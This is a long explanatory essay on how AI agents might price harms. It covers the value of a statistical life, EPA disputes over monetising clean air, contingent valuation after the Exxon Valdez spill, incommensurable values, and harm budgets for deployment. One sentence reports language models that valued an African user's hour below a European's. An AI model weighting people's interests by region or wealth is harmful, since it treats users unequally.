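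A duty of loyalty would help travellers and shoppers more than the other people in this section. A company's customer-service agent acts for the company, so the duty gives customers no claim on it, and those who want a refund have to rely on consumer law. A fully loyal agent may also be worse for outsiders. Riedl and Desai describe bots that reserve restaurant tables so that their owners can resell them. The bots do what their owners want, but diners pay more, and the restaurant is left with empty tables when nobody buys the reservations. Agency law protects such third parties mainly by encouraging agents to disclose whom they represent and by holding principals to the deals their authorised agents make. Riedl and Desai would have AI agents make the same disclosure, so that a restaurant could accept a booking from a regular customer's agent and refuse one from a reseller's.

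## Pricing a risk of death: the value of a statistical life

AI agents sometimes impose small risks of death on other people. A driving system decides how much room to leave a cyclist, and a pharmacy's agent decides whether to query an unusual dose. Few people can readily put a price on a slightly higher chance of death. Governments have faced this problem for decades, because a crash barrier or a limit on soot costs money and saves an uncertain number of lives. Many use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which scales people's trade-offs between money and small risks of death up to one expected death.

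### What the number means

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1,000 dollars a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying that year. The VSL is the payment divided by the added risk:

VSL = 1,000 / (1/10,000) = 10,000,000 dollars.

Together the workers receive 10 million dollars, and on average one more of them dies. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

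None of these workers has agreed to die for 10 million dollars, and most people would refuse to die for any sum. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, calls the VSL "emphatically not the value of a human life". The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, and we can infer very little from it about large ones.

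The standard model in economics shows why. Let p be a person's chance of dying, w their wealth, u(w) how well off they are if they live, and v(w) the value to them of leaving that wealth to others if they die. Their expected utility is (1 − p)u(w) + p·v(w). The payment that just makes up for a tiny increase in p, per unit of risk, is

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + p·v′(w)].

The numerator is how much better it is to live than to die. The denominator is how much one more dollar is worth to the person. An extra dollar is worth less to rich people, so their VSL is higher even if they value their lives no more than anyone else. The VSL also changes with p, the risk of death. Money is usually worth less to people after their death, so the denominator shrinks as death becomes more likely, and each further unit of risk requires a larger payment. Someone who accepts 1,000 dollars for a risk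 of 1 in 10,000 may well refuse a million for a risk of 1 in 10.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Analysts at the time mostly valued a life at the future earnings lost if the person died, which made a pensioner's life worth almost nothing. Schelling proposed asking what a reduction in risk was worth to the people who would benefit from it. He also observed that the public will send money to save one sick child in the news, but hardly reacts to a tax cut that would let hospitals decline and cause a few more deaths. These deaths are statistical, because nobody knows in advance who will die.

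### Where the estimates come from

Most American estimates come from wages. Economists use data on many workers to estimate how pay rises with the risk of death on the job, after allowing for factors such as education, experience and industry. If an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 goes with 2 percent higher pay, and the average salary is 50,000 dollars, the premium is 1,000 dollars and the VSL is 10 million dollars.

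Estimating the value of a statistical life from the extra pay for dangerous work only works if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. People who mind danger least are most likely to take dangerous work, so their premium may be too low for everyone else. Other problems push the estimate up. Dangerous jobs are often hot, noisy or exhausting, and a study that can't measure these things will attribute the whole premium to the risk of death. Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find a clear premium.

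Researchers can instead ask people directly, for example how much more they would pay for a safer bus service. Surveys can cover retired people, parents deciding for children, and deaths from cancer, which are mostly missing from wage data. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. For example, someone might offer 50 dollars to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and only 60 dollars to remove a risk twice as large. The first answer implies a VSL of 5 million dollars and the second 3 million.

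A 2025 OECD review, cited by Resources for the Future, compared 277 studies from 49 countries that estimate the value of a statistical life. The figures that agencies take from such studies have changed a lot. The Department of Transportation started with 2.5 million dollars in 1993, according to *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008). Its 2013 guidance used 9.1 million for a base year of 2012. Inflation alone would have raised the 1993 figure to only about 4 million, and most of the remaining increase came from relying on newer studies. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, now gives 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025.

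The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long recommended valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts raise for inflation and income growth. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major regulations, gives agencies a range whose upper end is $10 million in 2001 dollars, or roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars.

### The case for stating a price

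The best-known defenders of the VSL are Kip Viscusi, an economist who produced many of the wage estimates, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama. Their argument, which Viscusi makes in *Pricing Lives* (2018) and Sunstein in *Valuing Life* (2014), has roughly these steps:

1. Every decision about safety implies a price for reducing the risk of death, whether or not anyone states it.
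2. Stating the price lets a government treat similar risks consistently, and so save more lives for the same money.
3. The price should come from the trade-offs that people make for themselves, since it is their money and their risk.

Suppose a county turns down a $30 million crash barrier that would probably prevent two deaths. If the councillors believed that forecast, they acted as if preventing a death was worth less than $15 million. A decision threshold implies a ratio between the costs of errors in the same way.

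Steven Kelman, a political scientist, attacked the wider method in "Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique" (1981). Kelman argued that an act can be wrong even when its benefits exceed its costs, because people have duties and rights as well as interests. On this view, an implied price may be a by-product of a decision that someone made for other reasons. Kelman also worried that pricing something can make people value it less, since people honour some things partly by declaring them not for sale.

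The usual reply is that duties rarely settle how much safety to buy. A county with a duty to protect motorists still has to divide a limited budget among barriers, lighting and ambulances. This reply seems right for public budgets. It is less convincing for a company that knows its product will kill some customers and can afford to fix it, because the duty not to harm people may then settle the matter without any calculation.

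### What consistency gains and leaves out

The argument for consistency is that the same money can save more lives. If one programme spends 50 million dollars for each death it prevents and another spends 2 million, moving 50 million dollars from the first to the second would lose one life and save 25. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that reallocating American spending on life-saving measures in this way could save about 60,000 more lives a year.

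Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, and Frank Ackerman, an economist, disputed that estimate because many of the expensive measures in it had never taken effect, so no money was being spent on them that could be moved elsewhere. They made broader objections in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002). Using a single VSL equates a risk that a skier chooses with one imposed by someone else's factory. Analysts also discount future benefits, so a death in 30 years counts for 41 percent of a death today at a rate of 3 percent a year, and only 13 percent at 7 percent. Effects that nobody can price tend to be left out of the total.

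Defenders have answers to most of these objections. Sunstein has argued for different values for different kinds of risk, so that a slow death from cancer might count for more than a sudden one. The case for discounting is that money invested now could prevent more deaths later, though that only helps future victims if somebody invests it for them. The objection that unpriced effects disappear is harder to answer, because it concerns how officials use the method, which a better estimate of the VSL cannot fix.

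### Whose trade-offs, and with whose consent

Sunstein's case for using people's own trade-offs is strongest when the same people pay for a protection and benefit from it. For example, a drinking water rule might remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and add 100 dollars to every household's bill. If the people at risk would pay only 60 dollars to remove it, forcing them to pay 100 makes them worse off by their own standards. They might prefer to spend the money on a safer car or a better school.

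Pollution usually puts people at risk without paying them or asking them. For example, a factory wants to expand without doing either for its 10,000 neighbours. The expansion would bring in 15 million dollars of extra profit and expose each neighbour to an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death. With a VSL of 10 million dollars, it passes the test by 5 million dollars. But the workers whose wages produced that VSL got 1,000 dollars each and could have turned the job down.

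Defenders reply that requiring everyone's consent would let any one neighbour veto a road or a hospital. They add that over many such decisions most people gain more than they lose. The second argument depends on the gains and losses evening out, which is doubtful for people who live next to the factories.

The VSL also depends on which question the neighbours are asked. Each might pay at most 1,000 dollars to prevent the risk but demand at least 3,000 dollars to accept it. The first answer gives a VSL of 10 million dollars, which would allow the expansion, and the second gives 30 million, which would stop it. Kelman pointed out that the choice of question depends on who already has the right to the clean air, which no survey of prices can establish. Kelman also noted that people may want laws to value safety more highly than they do when they shop. Critics reply that it is easy to vote for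 safety when someone else will pay for it.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, raised a deeper problem in "Trying to Value a Life" (1978). Suppose a project will certainly kill one of 10,000 people, and each of them would accept 1,000 dollars for the risk before it starts. If they then learned who would die, no amount of money would satisfy that person. The project and the death are the same in both cases, and the price is finite only because nobody knows who the victim will be. Yet the government knows from the start that no sum could compensate the victim, whoever it is. Broome concluded that these payments do not measure what the victim loses.

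One answer is that people can reasonably agree to a rule before they know how it will affect them. Ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians, but nearly everyone is safer in a town that has them. This is a good reason to accept a risk when the people who bear it also benefit and nobody can tell who the victim will be. The argument is much weaker when a decision-maker knows who is in danger or could easily find out, as an AI agent with access to customer records often could.

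### Age and income

If the VSL comes from people's own trade-offs, it should differ between people, and the formula implies that it should be higher for the rich. American agencies use one figure for everyone in the country, rich or poor. But they accept that income matters over time, and raise the figure every year as the nation's average income grows.

Whether the VSL should vary with income depends on who pays. Suppose a filter costing 10 million dollars would prevent one death in a town of 10,000 people. Residents of a rich town would pay 2,000 dollars each for it and residents of a poor town 500, which gives VSLs of 20 million and 5 million. If national taxes pay for the filters, using separate values would protect the rich town and leave the poor one exposed. If each town pays for its own, a uniform value of 10 million would make the poor residents spend 1,000 dollars each on something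 worth 500 dollars to them. Sunstein accepts different values in cases like the second, where the beneficiaries bear the full cost. The language models that priced an African user's hour below a European's made a similar adjustment without accounting for who was paying.

Varying the value by age has been even more contentious. In a 2003 analysis of the Bush administration's Clear Skies air-pollution plan, the EPA included a calculation with a VSL 37 percent lower for older people. Protesters called it a "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it. The economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi wrote in 2023 that agencies had avoided devaluing older people's lives since then.

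In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that let its analysts double the VSL for children, to $26 million, as a check on their main results. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 through a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. The Commission said the evidence came from four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida, none of which concerned dangerous products. It also objected that the value would halve on a child's eighteenth birthday, and that a doubled figure might look like an attempt to inflate the benefits of rules it already wanted. It now considers itself bound by the White House's guidance, which in 2024 it had said did not apply to it.

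Counting years of life instead of lives would avoid the sudden drop at 18. Susan Dudley, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under George W. Bush, favours this in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*. She thinks society would pay more to let an 8-year-old live to 81 than to let an 80-year-old do so. As a rough illustration, a VSL of 10 million dollars spread over 40 remaining years is 250,000 dollars a year. At that rate, the child's 73 extra years would be worth 18.25 million dollars, and the 80-year-old's one extra year would be worth 250,000 dollars.

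Many people share Dudley's intuition, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that people should set the price themselves. Older people often have savings and little else they would rather buy, so the amount they would pay for safety doesn't fall in proportion to the years they have left. Anyone who counts life-years is overriding those preferences in favour of a principle of fairness, which may be a good one but can't be derived from wage data.

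### The EPA stops pricing clean air

In January 2026 a dispute broke out over whether to use a price at all. The EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on emissions from new gas-burning turbines, announced that the agency would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, and people breathe them deep into their lungs. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change applies to everything the EPA's air office proposes.

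Until then the calculation had four steps. Analysts estimated how far a rule would reduce emissions, and then how far that would reduce the pollution people breathe. They used epidemiological studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses this would avoid, and multiplied the number of deaths avoided by the VSL. The agency now intends to report only the emissions until it is "confident enough in the modeling".

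Its main reason is that single dollar figures gave the public a false sense of precision, especially now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It also doubts that reducing pollution below the legal limits has much benefit, since it says those limits are widely understood to separate clean air from unacceptable air. It also objects that reductions in fine particles and ozone accounted for most of the benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of the EPA's air office, told the Times that business groups had complained about this for years (reprinted by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026).

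Resources for the Future, whose economists have worked on these methods for decades, disputes each point. The EPA already published ranges alongside its best estimates, and had surveyed experts to measure their uncertainty about how many deaths particles cause. The legal limits are policy decisions, and the EPA itself wrote in 2024 that studies continued to find no level below which particles are safe. A 1974 law set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel, but the limit also prevented road deaths, and ignoring that by-product would have made the law look worse than it was.

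Resources for the Future's strongest objection is that the turbine analysis reports the rule's costs to industry in dollars even though those costs are uncertain too. The analysis briefly discusses that uncertainty and acknowledges that the figures may be too high. If uncertainty were a good reason to leave out a dollar figure, it would apply to costs as well as benefits.

Dudley agrees with the EPA that its old estimates were probably too high. The agency multiplied cautious assumptions together, which compounded their effect, and treated all fine particles as equally harmful, whether toxic or ordinary dust. Dudley also finds it hard to believe that cutting one pollutant accounts for half of the benefits of all federal regulation. These problems, if real, call for smaller estimates and wider ranges, but Dudley rejects leaving the benefits out.

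The Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, reports that the EPA accounted for 71 percent of the benefits that the government expressed in dollars for major federal rules between 2006 and 2016, and that 95 percent of the EPA's share came from air-quality rules. By these figures, air-quality rules produced about two-thirds of the total.

### How a blank becomes a zero

An EPA spokesperson denied that the agency had stopped caring about health, telling ABC News (2026) that not monetising an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" it. In principle that is true, since an official can give great weight to a health effect described only in words. But an effect with no dollar value is left out of the total when someone adds up the costs and benefits.

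Consider a rule that costs 100 million dollars a year and prevents 30 deaths:

| How analysts treat the deaths | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths at 10 million dollars each | 300 million | +200 million |
| A sceptic's estimate of 12 deaths at 10 million each | 120 million | +20 million |
| No dollar value | blank | −100 million |

Leaving the entry blank gives the same total as entering zero. Even the sceptic, who thinks the original estimate was two and a half times too high, would keep the rule. Someone who accepts the estimate of 30 deaths and still rejects the rule must value preventing a death at less than $3.3 million. If the table has a blank, they never have to say so.

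Analysts can leave out the price of a death honestly by reporting what the rule costs for each death it would prevent, here 3.3 million dollars, and letting readers judge whether that is worth paying. But they need an estimate of the deaths to do this, and tons of emissions are no substitute. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that the final turbine rule will cut nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and particles, by up to 296 tons a year by 2032. The version that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 would have cut them by 2,659 tons. Most readers don't know how the difference of 2,363 tons affects people's lungs. It's impossible to know whether a price would have changed the EPA's decision.

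The courts may not help much. Holmstead told NPR that agencies have to consider both benefits and costs, but that no enforceable requirement specifies how (remarks reprinted by Bracewell, 2026).

### The vehicle standards: one repeal, several totals

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. Officials said this would save Americans 1.3 trillion dollars. FactCheck.org explains in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (2026) that this figure counts only the avoided cost of fuel-saving technology and charging equipment. In one EPA scenario, which used the government's central forecast of fuel prices and counted fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life, the repeal also added almost 1.5 trillion dollars of costs, mostly for fuel and maintenance, for a net loss of 180 billion dollars. Other scenarios assumed cheaper oil,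 or counted only the first two and a half years of fuel savings, or both, and most of the scenarios showed a net gain. None included health or climate benefits.

The choice of two and a half years depends on how one interprets car buyers' behavior. Some evidence suggests that they will pay no more extra for an efficient car than it saves them in fuel over about 2.5 years. If they are overlooking the later savings, those savings are still real and an analyst should count them. If they dislike something else about efficient cars, that dislike may cancel out the later savings. In half of its scenarios, the EPA assumed that such dislike fully explained why buyers won't pay more. The wage studies behind the VSL have the same problem, since a worker who accepts a dangerous job for little extra pay may not mind the danger or may not know about it.

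A dozen researchers, one of them from Wharton, reworked the EPA's analysis in *Science*. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that their corrections turn the projected gain into a net loss of $670 billion. *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026), an Associated Press story in AgriNews, reports that the EPA had counted only 23 cents of each dollar buyers would save on fuel, and that the researchers also corrected its treatment of technology costs and of how much people drive. One of them, Antonio Bento, said the economic case for the repeal fails even with the environmental debate set aside. The EPA stands by its analysis and says it used established models and updated its assumptions about fuel prices and demand for electric cars.

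Resources for the Future reached a similar total by a different route. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) models cars and other light vehicles up to 2050. The running total changes sign three times as each item goes in:

| Item added | Amount (billion dollars) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' gains, mainly cheaper vehicles | +717 | +717 |
| Consumers' higher fuel costs | −887 | −170 |
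| Manufacturers' extra profits | +864 | +694 |
| Climate damage | about −1,400 | about −710 |

In this model, someone should support the repeal if they value climate damage at zero, but not if they accept the institute's price for it. The EPA left out climate damage, arguing that the repeal would change temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The institute replies that small effects from many policies add up. The model leaves out the health effects of dirtier air, which would make the loss larger. FactCheck.org cites an estimate by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, of up to 58,000 more early deaths by 2055. At 10 million dollars each, 58,000 deaths would add 580 billion dollars to the loss before discounting.

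Supporters and opponents of these standards have all claimed that cost-benefit analysis supports their position. *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, the paper in *Science*, attributes their contradictory conclusions to selective assumptions rather than changes in the evidence. This is a serious weakness in a method valued mainly for its consistency. But outsiders could find the errors and recalculate the total only because the EPA had published its scenarios, and few companies publish the loss values in their agents.

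### What a private deployer can borrow

The same arithmetic works well for small risks that an agent creates many times. Suppose a pharmacy's agent handles repeat prescriptions, a pharmacist's check costs 6 dollars, and an unchecked prescription has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing the patient. At the Department of Transportation's VSL, the expected loss from skipping the check is 14.20 dollars, so the agent should ask for it. A pharmacy that counted only its own liability, say an average of 1 million dollars for each death, would calculate an expected loss of 1 dollar and skip the check.

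The pharmacy doesn't need to settle every argument about the VSL first. At 14.2 million dollars, the check is worthwhile whenever the risk of death is above about 1 in 2.4 million. With a VSL half as large, the cut-off is about 1 in 1.2 million. The choice between these values matters only for prescriptions whose risk falls between the two cut-offs. But the pharmacy can't leave the risk of death out of the table because it is uncertain, since the agent would then count it as zero.

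The VSL is much less useful when the agent knows who is in danger and the danger is large. If a customer writes that they have taken three times the right dose and feel faint, the agent should tell them to call an ambulance. That advice doesn't depend on multiplying a VSL of 14.2 million dollars by a 1-in-50 chance of death to get 284,000 dollars, and abandoning the customer would be unacceptable even if helping cost 285,000 dollars. Broome's objection applies fully here because the victim is identified.

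A company also lacks the authority that makes an official VSL tolerable. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to publish a draft, take comments and explain its changes, and voters can remove the politicians who oversee it. A company that uses the government's number has not gone through this process and does not answer to voters, and it often keeps the money it saves by exposing other people to risk. It therefore makes more sense for a deployer to treat the VSL as the minimum value it places on a risk to someone's life than as a price at which it may impose that risk. Juries have sometimes punished companies for using it as such a price.

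Agencies' practice of using one figure for everyone is also worth copying. An agent may know a customer's address and spending, and could easily estimate a separate VSL for each person. If it used 14.2 million dollars for a wealthy patient and 4 million for a poor one, it would price the same 1-in-a-million risk of death at 14.20 dollars for the wealthy patient and 4 dollars for the poor one. The pharmacist's check costs 6 dollars, so the agent would request it for the wealthy patient and send the poor patient's medicine out unchecked.

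## Harms that resist a price

A pharmacy that needs a loss value for a small risk of death can use a government department's figure, but no department publishes one for letting an employer learn about a prescription or for reading a diagnosis aloud in a crowded shop. A harm can lack a price because nobody has measured it, because people give inconsistent answers when asked to value it, or because trading it for money is wrong or makes no sense. A deployer who confuses these reasons may commission a survey on a question that no survey can settle, or call a harm priceless when nobody has tried to measure it.

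Lost trust is mostly a problem of measurement. The bank in the fraud example may not know how a wrongful freeze changes what customers do later, but it could find out by comparing honest customers whose fraud scores fall just above the freezing threshold with those just below it, since the two groups are much alike. If 9 percent of the customers above the threshold close their accounts within a year, compared with 4 percent below it, the freezes drove away about 5 in every 100. This estimate is a minimum because it misses customers who stay but stop believing the bank's warnings, but including it in the table is still better than leaving trust out.

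### The price of privacy depends on the question

The price people put on their privacy depends on how the question is worded. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 to allow access to it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) found a similar effect in a field experiment in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, where people's valuations also depended on the order of the options.

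Suppose an agent can save 2 dollars of staff time by forwarding a customer's file to a repair firm, but someone who shouldn't see the file might get it. A single survey produced figures of both 5 dollars and 80 dollars for the cost of that exposure. At 5 dollars, the agent should forward the file whenever the probability of exposure is below 40 percent, but at 80 dollars the probability has to be below 2.5 percent.

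Part of this gap may be reasonable. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand, and they may demand a great deal for losing something that nothing they could buy would replace. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and other goods that people don't buy in markets, and that hypothetical questions don't fully explain it. The choice between 5 and 80 dollars depends partly on who already holds the right, as with the factory's neighbours and their clean air. If the data belong to the customer, the relevant figure is 80 dollars.

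### The Exxon Valdez and the 200,000 birds

Economists had already argued over unstable answers when much more money was at stake. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could calculate the value of their lost catch. But many Americans who would never visit Prince William Sound also cared about its wildlife, and their loss, known as passive-use value, did not show up in any market data. The main way to price it was contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for a particular public benefit.

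The economist Richard Carson helped run a survey of this kind for the state of Alaska after the Exxon Valdez spill. It estimated that Americans would pay about 3 billion dollars to avoid another such spill, as Carson (2012) recounts in *Contingent Valuation*. Lost recreation in Prince William Sound was valued at only 4 million dollars. Exxon settled for roughly 3 billion dollars, about 2 billion for the response and restoration and 1 billion for damage to natural resources.

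Exxon had expected a claim of this kind and hired a research team to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. One experiment had nothing to do with tankers. It concerned ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States where migrating waterfowl land and die. Respondents read about a plan to cover the ponds and wrote down the most they would pay for it. The versions differed in how many birds the plan would save each year:

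| Birds saved a year | Mean answer | Median answer | Value per bird if 100 million households paid the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $4,000,000 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $390,000 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $44,000 |

Shoppers in Atlanta don't represent the whole country, so the last column only illustrates what the problem would mean for an agent. A deployer who took the loss value of a dead bird from the first version would use a number about 90 times as high as a deployer who took it from the last.

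A second experiment, about protection from oil spills, found that the format of the question also affected people's answers. When asked to answer yes or no to paying 1,000 dollars, 34 percent said yes, but only 3 percent named 1,000 dollars or more when asked for the most they would pay.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could rely on such surveys. In its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), the panel found the bird result hard to explain as a consistent set of choices. If the first 2,000 birds were worth 80 dollars to the average respondent, each further bird might reasonably be worth less than the last, but it should still be worth something. Critics of the method thought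 people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which is the same however many birds are involved.

The panel nevertheless accepted the method under demanding conditions. It said interviewers should question a random sample of the public, preferably face to face, and describe the damage and the remedy accurately. The main question should be a vote on whether to pay a stated amount, with an explicit option not to answer. Interviewers should remind people of other uses for their money and of other, undamaged places, and ask them to explain their votes. The panel would call a survey unreliable if many people refused to take part, misunderstood the task, or didn't believe that the damaged area would recover as described. It would also do so if people's reasons for their votes had nothing to do with the cost or value of the plan, or if their answers varied too little with the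 size of the damage. A survey that passed could be "the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages, alongside other evidence.

Arrow and colleagues also recommended asking what people would pay, even though they considered the compensation people would accept to be the correct measure of damage already done. They wanted a cautiously low figure because people tend to exaggerate the compensation they would need. A low figure protects a defendant in court from paying too much, but in an agent's cost table it would favour the deployer over the people the agent harms.

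Carson blames the bird result on the questionnaire. Its three versions described the birds at risk as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so someone who thought in percentages would see almost no difference. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall in 2008 with 1% and 10% of the birds at risk, people offered significantly more for the larger number. Carson also counted 30 studies in which people asked about a larger benefit offered more than a separate group asked about a smaller one. In two of the most careful studies, on chemical deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation area in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger benefit.

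Jerry Hausman, an economist who had worked with Exxon, argues in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that respondents to contingent valuation surveys are often "inventing their answers on the fly". He considers their weak response to the size of a benefit the hardest problem to fix. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, accuse Hausman of reviewing the evidence selectively, but they don't think the debate is settled in the method's favour either. When Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, their first analysis was ambiguous about whether people's answers reflected the size of the spill.

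Carson's replies refute the claim that people always ignore the size of a harm, but they don't establish that people respond to it by the right amount, which setting a loss value requires. A survey passes the usual test if 10,000 leaked files draw a higher figure than 100, whether the higher figure is double the lower one or fifty times as large. An agent that handles both sizes of leak would behave very differently depending on which ratio it used. As a partial solution, the NOAA panel proposed asking people whether a new spill was worse than a few standard ones whose damage experts had already assessed, because market researchers had found people better at comparing things than at pricing them.

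### Trades that people refuse to make

A better survey doesn't help if people object to the question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls trading something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. "The Psychology of the Unthinkable" (2000), by Tetlock and colleagues, describes a hospital manager who can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny or on other things the hospital needs. In another version, the manager has only one liver and must choose between Johnny and another sick child. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred.

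Participants were angry with a manager who chose the money over Johnny. They also thought less of a manager who saved Johnny after a long deliberation than of one who did so immediately, so they treated even considering a price for the boy's life as an offence. When the choice was between two children, however, they preferred the manager who took a long time.

*Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, a conference poster, reports that many people also refused to put a price on personal data, and that offering the people concerned a share of the profits made no difference. A survey that discards such refusals measures the value of privacy only among people willing to sell it.

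Outrage doesn't prove a trade is wrong. Hospitals have to divide their budgets, and people who condemn the manager benefit from the equipment the money buys. But in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a reason to take the outrage seriously. She argues that we value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a tool, admire a painting, love a friend and respect a stranger. A price suits things we properly value for their use. Someone who would sell a friendship has misunderstood what a friend is, however large the sum.

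Harms to dignity fit this account well. An agent at a benefits office might make a man prove every year that his amputated leg has not grown back, because an annual check on everyone catches a few frauds. Paying him 50 dollars might make up for the lost morning, but it wouldn't make the demand less insulting, and he might reasonably find the payment insulting too. The office owes him an agent that doesn't ask for this proof. But respect for claimants, like the duties Kelman appealed to, doesn't determine how much the office should spend on finding other pointless questions in its forms.

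Philosophers often call such cases incommensurable, but the word has several meanings. According to *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, Anderson uses it for things that cannot be compared at all, while Ruth Chang uses it for values that cannot be placed on one numerical scale. An agent may still be able to tell which of two harms is worse without a shared numerical scale, but if the harms can't be compared at all, it has no ranking to follow.

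Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", a relation that numbers leave out. Suppose neither a career in accounting nor one in skydiving seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Chang concludes that the two careers are on a par.

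Chang argues in small steps that such things are still comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter. If the painter were slightly better, the two could still be compared, since such a small change surely can't make comparison impossible. Enough of these improvements would make the painter as good as Michelangelo, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time. No single grain seems to make the difference, but eventually the heap is gone. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap".

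A table of loss values cannot represent parity, in which two harms are comparable but neither is worse and they are not equally bad. A deployer who enters 300 dollars for both a leaked file and a missed appointment commits the agent to preferring whichever harm becomes a cent less costly. A range of acceptable cost ratios would record the deployer's judgment more accurately, but the agent still has to act on one ratio, and it should use that ratio consistently. If it instead tosses a coin whenever options are on a par, it may swap a good arrangement for a different one, and then swap that for a slightly worse version of the first.

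### Budgets instead of prices

Engineers have an alternative, which is to cap how often a harm may occur and leave it out of the price list. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, build this into a formula for choosing between AI systems. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. They divide failures into those with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, and those that can only be ranked by severity, such as the disclosure of sensitive data. For each request, a system's score is

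U − λ × (running costs + the sum of p × L over the priced failures),

where U is the value of the work it completes correctly, p is the probability of a failure, L is the damage it does, and λ converts costs into the units of U. Running costs include retries and human review. The severe failures have no L. Each has a harm budget ε instead, and a system is acceptable only if

p ≤ ε for every severe failure.

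The deployer applies the budgets before comparing scores. Suppose one system scores 80 cents a request and leaks data twice in every 10,000 requests, while another scores 70 cents and leaks less than once. If the budget is one leak in 10,000 requests, the deployer must choose the second system, and would have to even if the first scored 50 dollars a request.

Abbas and colleagues assign a harm to a budget by default, rather than a price, if it falls on people who did not accept the risk or if its price would rest only on an assumption. They count damage to everyone affected, including people outside the company. Under these rules, a leaked diagnosis gets a budget, while a wrongly frozen account might have a price for the staff time and a budget for the missed rent. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how well such budgets work in practice.

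*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related proposal in simulation. It studies agents that take irreversible actions based on something they remember, such as posting a parcel to an address stored 60 days ago. The agent acts only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a serious loss is below a cap. The cap makes a difference when a disaster is unlikely. An action that is certain to lose 1 dollar and an action with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 dollars have the same expected loss, but a cap of 1 in 2,000 on losses above 10 dollars blocks only the second.

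In 640 test cases, each run three times, 66.7 percent of the proposed actions proved harmful when nothing stopped them, partly because the researchers had deliberately made some memories out of date. Running every available check still let through 23.7 percent. When limits were combined with a method for choosing which memories to check, no harmful action passed, and 44.2 percent of actions went ahead, including all the safe ones. A separate measure of raw harm was still 7 percent. The researchers had tuned the method on similar cases, and when they applied its core to another set of tasks, it blocked a few safe actions.

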